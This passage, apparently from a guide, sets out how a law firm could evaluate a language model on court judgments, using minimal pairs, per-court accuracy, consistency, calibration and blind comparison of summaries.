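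2. **Minimal pairs.** Lawyers write pairs that turn on legal meaning, such as "The court dismissed the appeal, so the order below stands" and the same sentence with "allowed" in place of "dismissed". They also write the reverse case, in which the order falls and "allowed" is correct. A model that simply prefers the more common verb will then score 50%. If the model scores 95% and a model based on counting short word sequences scores close to 50%, the firm can conclude that the model links these outcomes to their effects. A low score on one type of pair tells the lawyers what to ask about in the next test.

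3. **Accuracy by court.** Lawyers write 200 questions for each court, with agreed answers, on matters such as who won and on what ground.

| Court | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supreme court | 96% |
| Appeal court | 95% |
| Employment tribunal | 94% |
| Immigration tribunal | 83% |
| Average | 92% |

The standard error of the tribunal's score is about 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain why it is 12 points below the other three. The firm can rely on the model's accuracy at the first three courts, but the 92% average would mislead anyone working on immigration cases. To find the cause, the firm adapts the prompt using separate immigration judgments and tests it on new questions. If accuracy rises to about 94%, the original prompt didn't transfer, and the firm should expect to adapt it again for any other new court. If accuracy stays at 83%, the judgments are harder or the model is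 weaker on them, and testing a stronger model on the same questions would help to tell which.

4. **Consistency.** The lawyers reword 100 of the questions in three further ways, and the model answers each version four times. If it is right on 95% of single attempts but right all 16 times on only 75% of the questions, the firm can use it to prepare answers that a lawyer checks. It shouldn't let the model answer clients unattended, even though the single-try score looks high.

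5. **Calibration.** If the model provides probabilities for its answers, the firm compares confidence with accuracy at each court. Suppose that answers with at least 95% confidence are right 97% of the time at the three main courts and 85% at the tribunal. The firm could then check only a sample of the confident answers at the main courts, but should check every answer about the tribunal's judgments.

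6. **Written summaries.** If the firm also wants summaries, lawyers compare the model's with ones written by colleagues, without knowing which is which, and record every error and omission. A model judge can take over a criterion once it agrees with the lawyers about as often as they agree with one another. The firm shouldn't use generative perplexity, because a summary made of standard legal phrases could get an excellent score while leaving out the decision.

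The firm should repeat the accuracy and consistency tests on fresh judgments whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because either change can make answers worse for one court while improving the average.
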